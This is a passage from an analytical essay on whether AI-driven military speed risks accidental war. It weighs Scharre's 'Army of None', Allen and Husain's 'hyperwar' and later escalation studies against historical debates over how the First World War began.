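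The Osprey shows that a military will rush a new machine into service and misjudge how safe it is. It is weaker evidence that commanders would give up the decision to fire, because they value control over their forces for its own sake. Scharre's point about competition is a better answer, because commanders who would rather keep people in charge may give up that control if they think keeping it will lose them the war. They have already accepted this for missile defense. Since the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. As Scharre says, though, militaries have seldom used these modes in combat, and shooting down a missile is much less likely to widen a war than attacking the ship that launched it.

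Keeping people in charge might not be enough to prevent a "flash war". Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined one in the military journal PRISM, in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific and afterwards nobody is sure what caused it. Neither side has used fully autonomous weapons, and people still give the orders, as they did in 1914.

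### The cases Scharre uses

Scharre draws most of his history from the Cold War. He uses it to show people preventing disasters that a machine might have caused.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. The system's satellites were new, and he did not fully trust them. He also thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

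Petrov's call to the radar stations was the kind of second check that can keep a leader from acting on a false alarm. It is unclear how close the world came to war that night because, as Scharre acknowledges, nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The shortage of time came from the speed of missiles and the fear of losing Soviet forces on the ground, not from automation.

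Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might reason about five missiles much as Petrov did. Scharre replied that it might, but doubted it would do so reliably. Nobody has data from real surprise attacks to train or test such a system. He would rather have an AI system look for reasons an alarm might be false, which could help an officer in Petrov's position make better use of a few minutes.

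Automation can also make it safer to wait. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked, but apparently the leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Scharre grants that in theory this reduced the need for haste, because Soviet leaders who doubted a warning could wait without losing their chance to strike back. The danger was that Perimeter might itself detect an attack that had not happened.

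Scharre's best evidence about instructions written in advance comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Before sending a U-2 spy plane over Cuba, Kennedy's advisers agreed that the United States would attack if someone shot it down. On 27 October 1962 a missile shot one down. According to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, the advisers then reconsidered, because the shootdown might have been an accident. If they had programmed their original decision into a weapon, it would have attacked. Scharre concludes that people are bad at predicting what they will want in a situation they have never faced.

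Soviet leaders had gone further than Kennedy's advisers by using predelegation, which gave subordinates authority in advance to use force under set conditions. The captain of the submarine B-59 was authorized to fire a nuclear torpedo if depth charges broke open his hull. On the day the U-2 was lost, American ships that did not know about the torpedo dropped small depth charges to make B-59 surface. By the crew's accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo prepared for launch, and only Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, opposed firing it.

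Other incidents in the crisis weaken the case for human judgment. Officers at an American air base test-launched an intercontinental missile on schedule without asking the White House. The general in charge of the US bomber force announced a higher state of alert over an open radio channel, which he had no authority to do. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon would not have disobeyed its orders as the general did. He thinks the missile test supports his view, because the officers followed old instructions without asking whether they still made sense.

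Scharre uses the Battle of New Orleans to illustrate the danger of weapons that nobody can recall. British and American troops fought the battle in January 1815, after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet reached them. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its commanders might similarly keep attacking after they have agreed to stop. The problem at New Orleans was slow communication, not fast fighting. Scharre could have used the railways of 1914 as his example instead, since the central problem in Schelling's account of mobilization was lock-in, where leaders cannot halt a plan without grave danger.

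### How much of the argument depends on 1914

*Army of None* mentions the First World War but says little about how it began. In chapter 18, on autonomous weapons and stability, Scharre quotes Schelling's warning about the premium on haste but leaves out the story of mobilization with which Schelling introduced it. He also cites the war there as one in which machine guns favoured the defender. An earlier chapter has one sentence on how the war began, in which a lone gunman kills Franz Ferdinand, "sparking a chain of events that led to World War I". Scharre uses the assassination to show that a small incident can bring on a war when tensions are high, and does not describe the events between it and the war. The index lists a single page on the events leading to the war and has no entry for mobilization or railways.

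In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cites the naval competition between Britain and Germany as a real arms race. He also says that fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop its own, which increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither much advantage. He does not discuss the July crisis or mobilization, and he mentions 1914 only when giving a figure for how much of the world's land Europeans controlled.

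Scharre therefore uses Schelling's principle but not Schelling's historical example, so his argument does not depend on the war-by-timetable account, which some historians reject. All four of Scharre's premises could still be true if every government in 1914 went to war deliberately. He would only need to add to his sentence about the assassination that five weeks of decisions separated it from the general war.

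None of Scharre's precedents is a war that began in the way he fears. In the Flash Crash, automated systems ran out of control, but in a market. In 1962 and 1983 people prevented a war that may or may not have been close, and readers have to imagine what machines would have done instead. New Orleans was a battle at the end of a war that governments had chosen to fight. The July crisis would be an example if the war-by-timetable account were true, but Scharre does not claim that it is. "There aren't really historical examples of accidental wars", he says in the 80,000 Hours interview, though he thinks miscalculation has been common.

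Schelling's principle also suggests why leaders might continue a fight that machines started, which the comparison with the stock market leaves out. Nobody decided to have the Flash Crash, and automated weapons might likewise produce the first clash on their own. But unless governments have delegated the whole war to machines, somebody must then decide whether to continue. Without a premium on haste, leaders could treat a battle between drones as an accident and call it off.

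Scharre expects they often would. In the interview he says a collision or mishap between autonomous craft would probably not lead to full-scale war by itself, unless leaders were looking for an excuse to fight. Leaders in Vienna used the assassination at Sarajevo as such an excuse.

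## Hyperwar and the belief in quick victory

Scharre treats the speed of machines as a danger, but *On Hyperwar* (2017), an essay by John Allen and Amir Husain for the U.S. Naval Institute, treats it as an advantage that the United States must gain before its rivals do. Allen is a retired US Marine Corps general who commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan. Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board.

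### A destroyer lost and a destroyer saved

During the Second World War, "hyperwar" meant a war with many theatres around the globe. Allen and Husain use it for a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The American air force officer John Boyd divided decisions in combat into the loop's four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A side that completes the steps faster can act before its enemy understands what is happening. In a hyperwar, people would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, act and adapt without further human input, so each pass through the loop would take almost no time.

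The essay opens with an attack on an American destroyer in January 2018. An undetected cyberattack has disabled the ship's sensors and locked its defensive weapons. A swarm of autonomous weapons then strikes in waves, some setting up attacks for others. The crew frees a few of the ship's weapons but cannot keep up with an enemy that decides and acts within seconds. A few minutes later the ship is burning and flooding, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship.

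Later in the essay, another destroyer faces the same kind of attack in May 2027. This time the ship's software defeats the cyberattack within microseconds, predicts a worse attack and warns the rest of the fleet. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset and launches a counter-swarm of autonomous aircraft with a sweep of his hand. Some of the attackers get through and kill or wound some of the crew, but automated systems help control the damage and the ship survives. Afterwards the captain realizes they had nearly lost the ship at almost every point where a person had to act.

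Allen and Husain wrote both endings, and besides being faster, their second ship has working sensors and a new weapon that the first lacks. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the rescue came from faster decisions. The captain also still makes the most important choice himself when he launches the counter-swarm, under wider authority predelegated to him when the threat level rose.

Outside the story, the two men give several reasons to expect machines to win. People get tired and can attend to only a few things at once, whereas anyone can create as many decision-makers as they need by copying software onto cheap hardware. A small force can beat a large one if it is stronger at one spot for long enough and the enemy cannot reinforce in time. Machines could repeatedly assemble such a force, strike and scatter. Robots need only energy and ammunition, and when one of them learns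 a skill, all the others can have it immediately.

Allen and Husain conclude that each decision in battle will take less than a second, and that the "decisive edge" will go to the side whose machines can make more decisions and take more actions at once without waiting for people. This edge is relative, so it disappears if both sides are equally fast.

Their precedents are cavalry, the rifled musket, and the German Blitzkrieg, which combined fast tanks, air support and radio. They warn that anyone unprepared for hyperwar will do no better than the Iraqi army did against American precision weapons, stealth aircraft and electronic warfare. They do not mention 1914, and neither does the published summary of a later talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), in which Allen recommended moving through the OODA loop so fast that opponents suffer a "moral collapse". According to the summary, if the United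 States adopts these technologies late, it will decide more slowly than its enemies and be easier to surprise.

Blitzkrieg and the Iraqi defeat fit the argument well, because in both cases only one side had mastered a new way of fighting. The rifled musket is a poor example. Once both armies had rifled weapons, as in much of the American Civil War, the main effect was to make attacking deadlier.

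### Speed as American policy

US leaders now share much of Allen and Husain's premise. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defence), signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior officers and officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

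The speed Hegseth asks for is mostly in acquiring AI. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board is to meet monthly and waive any rule that causes delay, unless the law requires that rule. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A military could do all this and still give its commanders hours to decide whether to fire.

Some of the projects do concern the speed of fighting. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth also wants monthly figures on "operational cycle-time", though he does not order anyone to remove people from decisions to use force.

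In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that military competition is not a race, because it has no finish line. An advance in AI also tends to help competitors, who can copy it or at least learn that it is possible. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some military leads last much longer. The American lead in stealth aircraft has lasted for decades because it depends on factories and on skills that are hard to steal, but they think AI is easier to copy.

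If they are right, the decisive edge that Allen and Husain describe may be real but brief. A brief edge helps only if a war comes while it lasts, and a government that expects to lose its edge may be tempted to fight before it does.

### Theories of easy victory

Neither Hegseth nor Allen and Husain promise a short war. The destroyer's battle lasts minutes, but a war can contain thousands of such battles. Still, a government that expects its machines to keep winning battles could easily come to believe that the enemy will soon give up. This would be a short-war belief, the expectation of winning quickly, usually by attacking. Many writers have blamed that belief for the outbreak of war in 1914.

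One of them is Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that Allen led when he gave his 2021 talk. In his Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often start wars because they have a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory. The theory often depends on a new technology that they believe they have mastered first. He thinks AI may be especially likely to inspire such theories because it can speed up war and help attack an enemy's command systems, and because it might appear to offer a quick way to eliminate the enemy's leaders.

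O'Hanlon's first example is Germany in 1914. He says its excellent railways and strong arms industry made it overconfident, which led to the Schlieffen Plan. His later examples include Hitler, who defeated France in 1940 with Blitzkrieg and the next year sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. American leaders trusted in helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, and in precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. In 2022 Vladimir Putin may have expected Ukraine to fall almost as easily as Crimea had in 2014.

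Allen and Husain cite blitzkrieg as an example of a new technology that transformed war, and O'Hanlon adds that its success affected the judgment of the man who used it.

O'Hanlon grants that some quick victories happen, but he doesn't count them, so a government can't use his list of failures to estimate how likely its own plan is to fail. The list does show that governments often wrongly expect a quick victory, and it would show this even without Germany in 1914.

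*The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*, a 2014 essay from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, suggests how confidence in a quick victory arises. European armies before 1914 had mostly used their new weapons against poorly equipped opponents in the colonies. American forces after 1991 likewise used precision weapons, stealth and data networks against enemies who had few or none. In both periods, soldiers had little chance to learn what would happen when both sides had the new technology. According to the essay, American planners used many war games to study the first days and weeks of a major war, but paid much less attention to what would happen after day thirty.

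The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence about wars in which both sides use the new technology. Arbel and Tokson report that both armies use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. When they wrote, in May 2026, the war was in its fifth year, so the drones had not made it short, although a few autonomous drones do not amount to a hyperwar.

### The cult of the offensive

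Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) is the best-known account of how faith in attacking could have caused the First World War. Van Evera argues that weapons were making defence stronger while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. Rifles, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders, as did railways, which could bring up reinforcements. Several recent wars had shown this. Armies adopted plans of attack anyway, and politicians and the public expected wars to be short. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, predicted a "brief storm".

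Some of the reasoning was very bad. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns help the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more, so Foch concluded that the attackers' advantage had grown too.

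But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they have to cross open ground to win. In an illustrative case, one bullet in a hundred hits a man in the open, one in a thousand hits a man in a trench, and the attackers need five minutes to cross. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers lose about 50 men on the way and the defenders lose 10. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers lose about 480 and the defenders about 90. Faster fire makes the same attack far bloodier. Foch had calculated how much faster both sides would shoot, but he assumed that this favoured the attackers, the side he preferred.

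Allen and Husain's argument has a similar gap. Machines may let both sides act much faster, but speed alone does not determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. In Allen and Husain's story, an automated attack sinks a ship without automated defences but fails to sink one that has them.

Van Evera is mainly concerned with how governments behave when they believe that attacking works. If conquest looks easy, expansion seems to require little sacrifice, and it also seems necessary because a neighbour could conquer just as easily. Governments therefore seek more territory and tighter alliances, and tighter alliances help a local quarrel spread.

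A small lead in forces also seems to matter more, because it could let an army take a lot of ground. This increases the pressure to act quickly. Van Evera says that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a side can mobilize or attack, how much doing so would change the balance of forces, and how much territory the new balance would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, nobody gains by moving first. In Allen and Husain's first scene, the attacker has complete secrecy, since the crew does not know anything is wrong until the swarm arrives.

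Faith in the offensive also makes states more afraid of changes that are still years away. Van Evera distinguishes preemptive war, in which a side attacks because moving first gives it an advantage, from preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Faith in the offensive encourages both. It also increases the possible gains from bluffing and sudden seizures of territory, but makes these tactics riskier because they threaten other states more directly. Finally, it leads governments to keep more secrets, so they understand one another less well in a crisis.

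Van Evera later turned this into a general theory. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) he argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. For 1914, though, his argument depends on people having believed conquest was easy, because it turned out to be very hard.

Many quotations support him. In early August Wilhelm II told departing troops that they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees". One of his generals expected to beat France in two weeks, then beat Russia, and then establish order in the Balkans. During the July crisis, the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

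The ambassador's report is more useful evidence than the emperor's statement, because it described the mood of the planners during the crisis itself. An emperor sending soldiers to war has reasons to sound cheerful whatever he thinks. But the report concerns only France, and Germany expected to fight Russia afterwards, so a general could believe in beating France in a month and still expect a long war.

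### What the planners expected

The political scientist Keir Lieber argues in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", hoping to dominate Europe and aware that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. He thinks they understood modern weapons well enough and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

Much of the evidence comes from the German historian Stig Förster. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, uncle of the Moltke who was chief of staff in 1914, had led the Prussian army to a rapid victory over France in 1870, helped by railways that assembled his troops quickly. Afterwards he thought it very unlikely that anyone would repeat this, because other countries were building railways too and would be able to deploy as fast as Germany had, which would benefit the defender most. According to Lieber, later planners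 shared these worries, and internal documents show that senior officers expected massive battles of attrition if they did not win quickly. The younger Moltke also wanted Germany to keep trading through a neutral Netherlands, which makes little sense if he expected the war to last a few weeks.

Lieber argues that some of the officers who best understood how long and destructive a war could become were also among the keenest to start one. If he is right, better information about modern war would not have stopped them.

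Other historians' work supports Lieber on the planners' doubts, but Stein finds that German officers disagreed about how long the war would last. The younger Moltke expected a long one and wanted to build up stocks of food and ammunition. The War Ministry blocked him because its officials believed that a modern economy was too delicate to stand a long war and that whoever lost the first battles would give up. Schlieffen had been convinced that he could beat France in a few weeks, and many of his former students agreed with him. The officers did agree that the war would be terribly destructive and that Germany needed a powerful offensive to shorten it.

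According to the Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe*, letters by Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Bethmann Hollweg, also show that people at German headquarters were certain of victory during the first month. But Riezler arrived at headquarters only on 17 August, when the war was going well for Germany, so his letters from there are better evidence of how success affected the people around him than of what the planners had believed in July.

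The historian David Morgan-Owen extends the argument to the other powers in *Imagined War* (2025). He doubts that military or political leaders on any side agreed that the war would be short. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, attacked in August 1914 to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, and did not expect one great battle to finish the war. The British government began raising new armies that could not be ready until well into 1915. Some people in France and Russia were more optimistic and thought that British sea power would end the war within four months by cutting off German trade. The famous phrase "over by Christmas" emerged after the war had begun, as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

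On Morgan-Owen's reading, planners wanted speed because they feared a long war. Germany is the clearest case. France, Russia and Britain together had more people and wealth, so Germany's chances would get worse as the war went on. Its planners needed an early victory, and they built a plan around it without being sure it would work.

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University who wrote a book on the "ideology of the offensive" in 1914, has defended the older view. He replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008) and restated his position for the website Good Authority in *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014). Every continental power planned to begin with an attack, he writes, mainly because its leaders thought this was the best way to defend themselves, when each would have done better on the defensive. He blames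 professional soldiers' preference for decisive operations and civilians' failure to supervise them.

Snyder's explanation doesn't require anyone to have believed in a short or easy war. He says that leaders at first feared a horribly destructive war that might set off revolutions. Over time they stopped asking whether war was better than peace and began asking whether it would be better to fight now or later. *Better Now Than Later* (2014) takes up the puzzle of why all the continental powers decided that 1914 was a good year to fight.

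It is puzzling that both sides were willing to fight in 1914, because one side's gain from waiting should be the other's loss. If Germany had a 60 per cent chance of winning in 1914 and a 40 per cent chance in 1917, then France and Russia had a 40 per cent chance in 1914 and a 60 per cent chance in 1917, so they should have wanted to wait. Part of Snyder's answer is that France and Russia each had an ally committed to fight in 1914, but could not count on that ally in 1917 and worried about facing Germany alone in some later crisis.

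Lieber and Snyder therefore disagree most about German motives and about whether the faith in attacking was a mistake that mattered. They are closer on how long the war was expected to last. Later scholarship has weakened the claim that everyone stumbled into war because they expected to be home by autumn. There is more support for the claim that soldiers put too much faith in attacking. Stein, who documents the doubts about a short war, still writes of a real "cult of the offensive" in Germany and other European armies.

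### Whether 1914 counts against hyperwar

O'Hanlon's account of 1914 is thus less convincing than his general warning. The Schlieffen Plan owed at least as much to fear as to overconfidence, and Moltke, who was in charge of it in 1914, doubted that it would bring a short war. An advocate of hyperwar who does not expect a quick victory could fairly reply that O'Hanlon's lesson does not apply to them.

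The revised history shows that Moltke knew the war might be long but still relied on speed, because he saw no other way for Germany to win. The offensive failed at the Marne after six weeks, and Germany then had to fight the war of attrition its planners had most wanted to avoid, without the stocks Moltke had asked for. A military can make the same mistake with AI, even if everyone in it doubts that wars are short, by spending so much on winning the first exchanges that it cannot fight on if they prove indecisive.

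The elder Moltke's point about railways also poses a problem for Allen and Husain. Railways gave Prussia an edge in 1870 much like the one Allen and Husain expect from AI, but by 1914 its neighbours had railways too. If AI spreads as Arbel and Tokson expect, the first country to adopt it may have a similar edge for a while and then have to plan for war against rivals that also have it.

Allen and Husain's best answer is that falling behind is dangerous too. The governments of 1914 thought so. Van Evera finds that they regarded a lead of one to three days in ordering mobilization as significant. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. Conrad feared that the Russians would attack his army while it was still assembling in Galicia, in the north-east of Austria-Hungary.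 On 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

Joffre's conclusion did not depend on a belief in easy victory. France had a strong neighbour that might invade, and it could not control how fast German trains ran, just as the United States cannot control how fast Chinese software runs. If Allen and Husain are right about what swarms will be able to do, a navy that refused on principle to automate its defences would risk losing its ships.

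Yet Van Evera quotes these men to explain why the crisis was so dangerous. Their fear of being late was an example of the premium on haste, and it could make war more likely even if each general was right about the risk to his own country. In Van Evera's view, their faith in attacking made the fear worse, since a few days' delay does less harm when defenders can hold their ground.

Russia was the slowest to mobilize in 1914, yet it was still fighting in 1917. It had a vast territory and powerful allies, however, and a smaller country might not have survived the same delay.

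Hegseth, Allen and Husain worry mostly about falling behind over years in what a military owns and knows how to use. The closest parallel in 1914 is Germany's fear of Russian rearmament, which Snyder says was about to increase Russia's military power by 40 per cent in three years. The fear was not foolish, but it led German leaders to prefer a war in 1914 to one in 1917. Arbel and Tokson see the same danger in an AI race, where a country that thought its rival was close to a decisive weapon might attack before the weapon was ready. Fear of falling behind is a good reason to keep up, but it becomes dangerous when a government that cannot keep up decides to fight while it still can.

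Much therefore depends on what a military automates. The second destroyer's defences give an enemy less to gain from a surprise attack and the captain less reason to fire first. The swarm that attacked the destroyer increases both incentives when a fleet lacks such defences. Snyder advises East Asian powers to remember that defence is usually the best defence, especially where sea separates them, which recalls Schelling's imaginary islands.

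Allen and Husain also describe a feature of their machines that would make this advice harder to follow. An operator could swap an aircraft's neural network to change its specialty from destroying air defences to fighting other aircraft. A rival counting the aircraft could not tell which kind it faced.

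## Escalation studies: what they found and what they take from 1914

A rival also could not tell by looking at an aircraft whether it needed a person's permission to fire. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, who works on international security, point out that the difference may be "little more than a checkbox to be clicked" on a screen. Their paper was an early study of how military AI could turn a crisis into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one. Such studies have since become common.

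Escalation studies take most of their history from the Cold War, although the July crisis seems an obvious precedent. Their evidence is mainly argument and analogy. Some researchers have tried to get better evidence by running wargames, in which people play the leaders of countries in an invented crisis, and more recently by having language models play the leaders.

### Swarms facing each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of armed drones close together. If one swarm attacked, the other would have a fraction of a second to respond, so software would have to decide whether to dodge or shoot back. It might respond to a false alarm, such as a glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. The rivals could not have tested the encounter in advance, and nobody can work out every way two such programs might interact.

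During the Cold War, people caught false alarms partly because they had time. Bombers and cruise missiles needed hours to arrive and ballistic missiles ten to thirty minutes, which was enough for a second check. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries will give up this time to have faster weapons. They cite the Flash Crash and the runaway book price on Amazon as evidence that programs can already get out of control when they interact. Scharre uses both examples too.

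The scenario has a weak point, because the pressure to use weapons before losing them is much weaker when the weapons are easy to replace. Altmann and Sauer expect many of the drones to be small and disposable, perhaps 3D-printed in large batches. (In an American test in October 2016, 103 tiny drones flew as one swarm.) A government that loses a few hundred cheap drones has lost little, so it can wait to find out what happened.

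The danger grows if drones threaten nuclear forces and not just other drones. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack nuclear missiles and command posts, or help to find submarines. An attacker might doubt that such a strike would work, but the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. They also think swarms would make a planned surprise attack more tempting, because swarms are cheap, hard to defend against and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Keeping people in charge of the weapons would not necessarily prevent such an attack, because a government would have chosen to launch it.

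They limit the argument about runaway escalation to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. Even so, they want a treaty banning these weapons outright. They considered a narrower agreement that would keep rival swarms apart or forbid attacks on nuclear forces, but thought that no country able to build swarms would give up so much capability.

Inspectors could not verify a ban by counting weapons, so each weapon would carry a tamper-proof recorder of its sensor data and the commands it received. If one country accused another of breaking the ban, an international body could ask for the records. Investigators might then learn who or what had decided to fire, but their inquiry would take far longer than the fighting. Their findings could still help leaders who wanted to treat a clash as an accident, if those leaders were willing to wait.

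### Whether speed rewards going first

Altmann and Sauer treat speed as destabilizing, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz is less sure. His article "When Speed Kills" (2019) is about two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and reduced human control. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the abstract of a talk on the same subject, he draws on security studies and "examples from military history".

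In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) writes that Horowitz argues speed could encourage a first strike, but that leaders may hesitate if they do not trust their own weapons or do not know how the enemy's are programmed to respond. Uncertainty about what rivals are building could also drive an arms race, if it outweighs officers' dislike of unproven systems. Horowitz thinks this is unlikely in the short term but is less confident about the long term.

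The earlier illustration of Schelling's argument can show both effects. In one case, a leader who expected to lose 20 by striking first, 100 by being struck first and 60 if both sides struck together would attack once the chance of an enemy attack exceeded 33 per cent. Now suppose the leader's autonomous weapons have an even chance of failing, and that failure would bring the same loss of 60 as both sides striking together. The expected loss from striking first rises from 20 to 40, and the threshold from 33 to 50 per cent. Unreliable weapons can therefore make a deliberate first strike less likely, although they also make accidents more likely.

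Testing makes a weapon less likely to fire at the wrong target, but it also gives a leader more reason to trust the weapon in a surprise attack.

Horowitz has also described how fear of speed could affect nuclear forces. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports his point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. Leaders of a nuclear-armed country who feared a sudden conventional defeat might automate their first-strike capability. This would be a form of predelegation prompted by the enemy's conventional weapons rather than its nuclear ones.

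Horowitz's article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* whose editors doubted that new technologies would transform war. Grauer's review summarizes two other articles that bear on haste. In one, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that when a military depends on a centralized information network, both sides have a reason to strike first. The enemy can gain a great deal by destroying the network, and the owner may want to use it while it still works. A more dispersed network reduces both incentives. Her argument is close to Schelling's comparison of bombers parked on a few airfields with missiles hidden in submarines.

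Caitlin Talmadge uses the most historical evidence. She studied new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and methods of attacking command systems during the Cold War, and found that these technologies by themselves rarely created reasons to escalate. Political and military leaders had chosen to develop them, and the technologies could then speed up an escalation that had other causes. If AI works the same way, a researcher who looks only at the technology will miss why a war began. But the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers, so her cases can't show what these technologies would have done in one.

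Grauer objects that the articles mostly consider one technology at a time, while militaries will use several together. A network secure against missiles, for example, may be vulnerable to a cyberattack.

### Mistaken beliefs between nuclear powers

Several studies focus more on what frightened governments may believe about AI weapons than on what the weapons can do. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin (2019) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collects the views of fourteen experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Satellites cannot measure the quality of a rival's software the way they can count its missile silos. The volume warns that a government might adopt an untested technology, or change its nuclear doctrine, only because it believed that a rival's AI could defeat its second-strike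 capability.

Most of the contributors' advice follows from their view that AI makes old problems worse. They suggested that governments could keep fewer nuclear weapons on high alert, promise not to use them first, and share more information. They worried more about militaries overlooking the limits of existing AI than about machines resisting human control. An AI system can perform very well in the conditions its developers trained it for and fail badly in slightly different ones, which are common in war.

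James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, offers the fullest theory in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021). He defines escalation as inadvertent when one side crosses a line that it considers harmless but the other side considers important. The action is deliberate, but its effect on the other side is unintended.

Johnson builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who in 1991 identified three main causes of such escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. The second is the "fog of war", the confusion that makes events hard to follow or control. The third is an offensive military doctrine, which leads armed forces to attack things the enemy cannot bear to lose.

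A war between the United States and China could combine all three. Johnson notes that the United States tends to favour attacks on an enemy's command systems, while China intermingles its conventional and nuclear missile forces. American officers might therefore attack a command post to stop conventional missiles, and Chinese leaders might think they were about to lose their nuclear ones. AI would make this fear more plausible if it helped the United States find mobile launchers and submarines. China might then have to choose between using its nuclear weapons and losing them.

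Chinese leaders' beliefs about whether the United States could destroy the Chinese force matter more than whether it actually could. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compares their worries with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when fears about the other side's missiles were exaggerated.

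He is less convincing on disinformation. His main example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false stories and doctored images spread on social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. He argues that they inflamed public feeling and encouraged calls for retaliation. But the attack had already given Indians a reason to want retaliation, and the example doesn't show how much the false stories added. People also didn't need advanced AI to spread them.

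Speed can also help. Johnson suggests that AI could improve China's early-warning system and help it distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warn that fighting at machine speed, together with automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), could increase the risk of unintended escalation, but they also think that autonomous systems, used properly, could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". A program that analyses a radar signal in one second instead of five minutes gives a leader nearly five more minutes to think, unless the missile also arrives five minutes sooner.

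*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, argues that autonomous weapons cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds. It argues that this leaves less time to think, and that an AI system might misread incomplete information and recommend attacking too soon. The group offers no measurements of how often this would happen. The experiment it cites is a simulation with language models, which it uses as evidence that AI can behave unpredictably, a separate problem from speed.

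### Where 1914 appears

The July crisis is absent from the text of all three studies in the table, although Johnson's notes contain a trace of it.

| Study | Is 1914 discussed? | Feature of 1914 used | Author on 1914 cited | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Sauer (2017) | No | None | None | Cold War false alarms, the Flash Crash, Amazon prices |
| Johnson (2021) | No | None directly | Van Evera, in a note | Cold War theory, recent crises in Asia |
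| Belfer Center (2025) | No | None | None | Military AI in Ukraine and Israel |

Johnson cites Van Evera's article on the cult of the offensive in a list of important works on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, but he does not use its account of the First World War. He also cites Schelling's *Arms and Influence* several times. He comes closest to discussing the railways when he lists "crisis mobilisation" among the ways states respond to a threatening rival and refers the reader to Schelling.

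Altmann and Sauer take their definition of crisis stability from a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and do not cite Schelling. The report calls a weapon destabilizing if it adds to the incentives to launch a nuclear attack, particularly "before there is much time to collect reliable information". This is very close to Schelling's premium on haste. By 1985 the idea was so familiar that an official report could use it without mentioning the trains of 1914.

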